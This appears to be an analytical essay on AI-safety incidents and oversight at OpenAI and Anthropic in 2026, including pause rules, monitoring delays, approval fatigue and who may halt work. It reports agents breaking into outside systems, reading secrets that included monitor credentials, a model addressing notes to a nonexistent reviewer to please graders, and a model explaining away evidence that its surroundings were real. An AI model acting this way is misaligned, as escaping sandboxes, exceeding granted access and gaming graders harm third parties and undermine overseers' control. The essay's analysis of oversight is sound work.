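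OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new procedure, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

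By its own estimate, made after the event, OpenAI's current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier page would not have helped if the people who received it had made the same decision as in June, so the new default probably matters more than the faster alert.

The rule leads to more false halts. Suppose the software pages staff 50 times a month and one page is about a real problem. If staff can clear 40 of the 49 false alarms in time, they will pause ten activities, nine of them needlessly. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so the actual number of needless halts is unknown. The rule also gives responders who want to avoid a pause a reason to declare an alarm false too quickly.

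OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This is roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the machine acts unless a person steps in. It resembles the vigilance device on a train, which stops the train if the driver doesn't respond. The software would have made no difference on 27 June, when the staff responded but made the wrong decision.

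### The August pause

OpenAI also stopped some of its own training. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

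OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach a level of hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

The company's management made this decision after the damage had occurred. No software triggered it, and OpenAI doesn't report who proposed it or whether anyone objected. One purpose was to extend monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI estimates that the extended monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a company behind schedule would have a reason to cut it back.

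### Three months at Anthropic

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside testing environment had an open internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation that found the incidents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, summarises Anthropic's account: the earliest incident happened in April, nobody detected it for roughly three months, and the company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

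Anthropic explains that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. In a later assessment, it acknowledges that its checks before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic then paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

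Anthropic had stopped work twice earlier in the year without being forced to by a public incident. In February, staff noticed a model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, a sign that it was learning to please its graders. They undid three days of training. In April, when new training environments were arriving faster than people could check them, the company froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and restored them only after repairs.

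The April freeze is a good example of preoccupation with failure, the first of the five high-reliability practices. Yet the earliest break-in happened that month, in a kind of test that Anthropic was not watching closely. An organisation can be alert to one danger and miss another, so a single score for its complacency would be misleading.

| Event in 2026 | Who or what noticed | Time taken | What people did |
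|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model learns to please its graders, February | Staff | Within a few days of training | Undid three days of training |
| Anthropic models enter outside systems, from April | Staff reviewing records in July | About three months for the earliest | Paused some tests and training |
| Agents take over OpenAI's software store, 26 June | A monitoring tool | One day | Let the test continue |
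| The same store fails, 4 July | Monitoring software | One day | Took it offline, then resumed testing |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring tool | Eight days from the start of the attack to OpenAI's alert | Stopped the tests, later paused some training |

People made every decision in the last column. Software raised three of the alarms, and after one of them staff let the work continue.

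The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Anthropic. Its software flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why the reviewers did this. They had a growing backlog, and the company admits its flags need to be more precise, so the reviewers may have been overworked or used to false alarms. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

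### Approving commands all day

People who supervise agents in everyday work make many more decisions than OpenAI's responders did. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

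Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure doesn't by itself show complacency, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work, but they may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of scrutiny.

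Mitchell and colleagues cite research that suggests why developers might check an agent's plans closely but its commands only lightly. Experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, so they could examine a plan carefully, approve it, and then approve a command that departed from it with little scrutiny.

Anthropic's better evidence comes from a planted-error test. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that had no effect if approved. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

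People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits earlier research on attention during long periods of watching.

The human check would have added little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, so using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937.

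One limit of the test is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Another is that Anthropic makes the classifier. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may block harmless actions and allow some risky ones.

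False blocks are a fairly minor problem in this setting. When the classifier stops a command, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking for permission each time. That limits the disruption, but it returns the decision to people who may be paying less attention by then.

Many users were already avoiding the requests. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks. Like the nurses who silenced their alarms, these users turned off a safeguard because it interrupted them too often. Anthropic made the classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August. In an update dated 22 October, it said it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week.

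Approving a bad action may also affect later models. Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless oversight could affect training, because developers train models partly on human feedback. Their paper presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

### Stopping an agent and stopping a team

Software that stops an AI agent is already in use. After the July incidents, Anthropic built another classifier for its tests. It detects attempts to leave the testing environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has a similar monitor for Astra that can stop an agent's work automatically. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, the monitor may ask the user to review the action, but elsewhere the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

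These systems can delay the people who depend on an agent, but they judge the agent's actions rather than the human team's behaviour. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in their reports on the summer cover models, networks and accounts, and don't include software that halts a team for complacency, over-confidence or groupthink. The closest is OpenAI's plan to end a test when nobody answers, which doesn't require judging how the staff think.

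An AI company could still collect useful evidence about its reviewers by having a second group re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms and record how many were real. If reviewers dismissed 200 alarms in a month and a check of 50 found that ten were real, they probably dismissed about 40 real problems. The company could also plant a few false alarms and known faults, as in the test of permission requests. Results like these would justify adding a second reviewer, one of the middle steps of the graded response, without anyone having to decide whether the first reviewers were complacent or overworked.

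An AI monitor's equipment could be a target, which is one of two reasons to be particularly cautious about giving it more power than that here. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to disable the tool, but agents that can obtain such credentials might be able to interfere with a monitor or trigger a halt.

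The other is that the monitor could make the mistake it is supposed to detect. According to the letter from Casar's office, Anthropic reported that one of its models, Mythos 5, correctly recognised that publishing some software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning. It closely resembles how a group explains away warnings in Janis's account of groupthink. A monitor built on a similar model might accept an equally convenient explanation from the staff, or invent one.

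### What the developers' rules allow a model to do

A language model can object without having the authority to halt work. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Under it, Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not deceive or sabotage the people in charge, or resist being shut down or retrained.

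Under the constitution, Claude should also rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could be serious. Claude may, however, use a channel for reporting certain concerns if someone with the authority to do so provides one. Claude should preferably raise doubts before a task begins, since abandoning a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting, as when a surgeon stops with an artery open.

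The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, similarly tell models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and not to adopt avoiding shutdown as a goal. Models may act on such matters if their instructions provide for it, as when an operator tells a model to stop a process once it has used a certain amount of computing power.

Neither document therefore lets a model halt its developers' work on its own, but neither rules out a halt that someone with authority has approved in advance. Such a halt would go further than a refusal, after which staff can still do the task themselves or give it to another system, much as an Ontario employer can offer a refused job to someone else. The distinction is less clear if a team relies on a single model for nearly everything, because a refusal could then stop the work.

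If a company gave an AI system the authority to stop work, the wording of that authority would matter a great deal. A model told to stop a test if an agent reaches the internet has little to interpret, but one told to stop work if the team becomes over-confident would have to judge the people who give it instructions.

At an AI company, the rule that a monitor may not halt its own updates or shutdown would have to cover work on other models too, because much of the work it could halt there is retraining, restricting or shutting down AI systems. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. No monitor should have been able to delay that order on the grounds that the people giving it were acting in haste.

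### Employees, outsiders and fixed limits

Employees are the quickest alternative, provided that they have the information and the right to act. OpenAI's paged responders can now end an experiment, and the company is building tools to let them stop every test of a given type at once. It also plans to define who may pause or restart work after an agent misbehaves. A clear rule would help, but experience with stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon suggests that people also have to recognise the danger. For example, the staff who saw the agents' messages in May may not have known how much those messages mattered.

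Whistleblower laws protect people who warn others, but don't give them the power to stop work. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such a law could help an engineer whose manager kept dismissing warnings over several months, but it would have been too slow for a three-day attack.

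Outside evaluators don't depend on the company for promotion, and they sometimes notice what it has missed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. But outsiders see only what their access allows. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the attack. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

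Those dates leave out the warning signs in May and the days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. The investigators were also studying the agents, so their work can't establish why the on-call staff let the test continue. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would help prevent the next incident, but to stop an incident in progress, an evaluator would have to work inside the company, watch the tests as they ran and have the authority to end them.

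A board committee can restrain senior managers, which few employees or evaluators can do. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and advises the leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. These bodies are better suited to deciding whether to train or release a model than to answering an alert at night. They also need information that doesn't come only from the managers they oversee.

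Companies can also decide in advance what result should make them stop, which avoids arguing about it when a release is due. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August the company thought that its model Astra might be Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that it was. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added safeguards, and then judged them sufficient for release.

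A threshold of this kind is less strict than the limits that trigger a reactor shutdown, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough, and can also change the threshold. Anthropic had pledged to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that pledge in February. It argued that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones could move ahead.

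Few outside rules govern who can stop work at an AI company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

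Competition of this kind limits what any monitor of over-confidence could achieve. Pachocki wrote on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A company can understand a danger, describe it in public and still continue because its rivals will. A monitor that checked its leaders' writing for complacency or hubris would find little of either.
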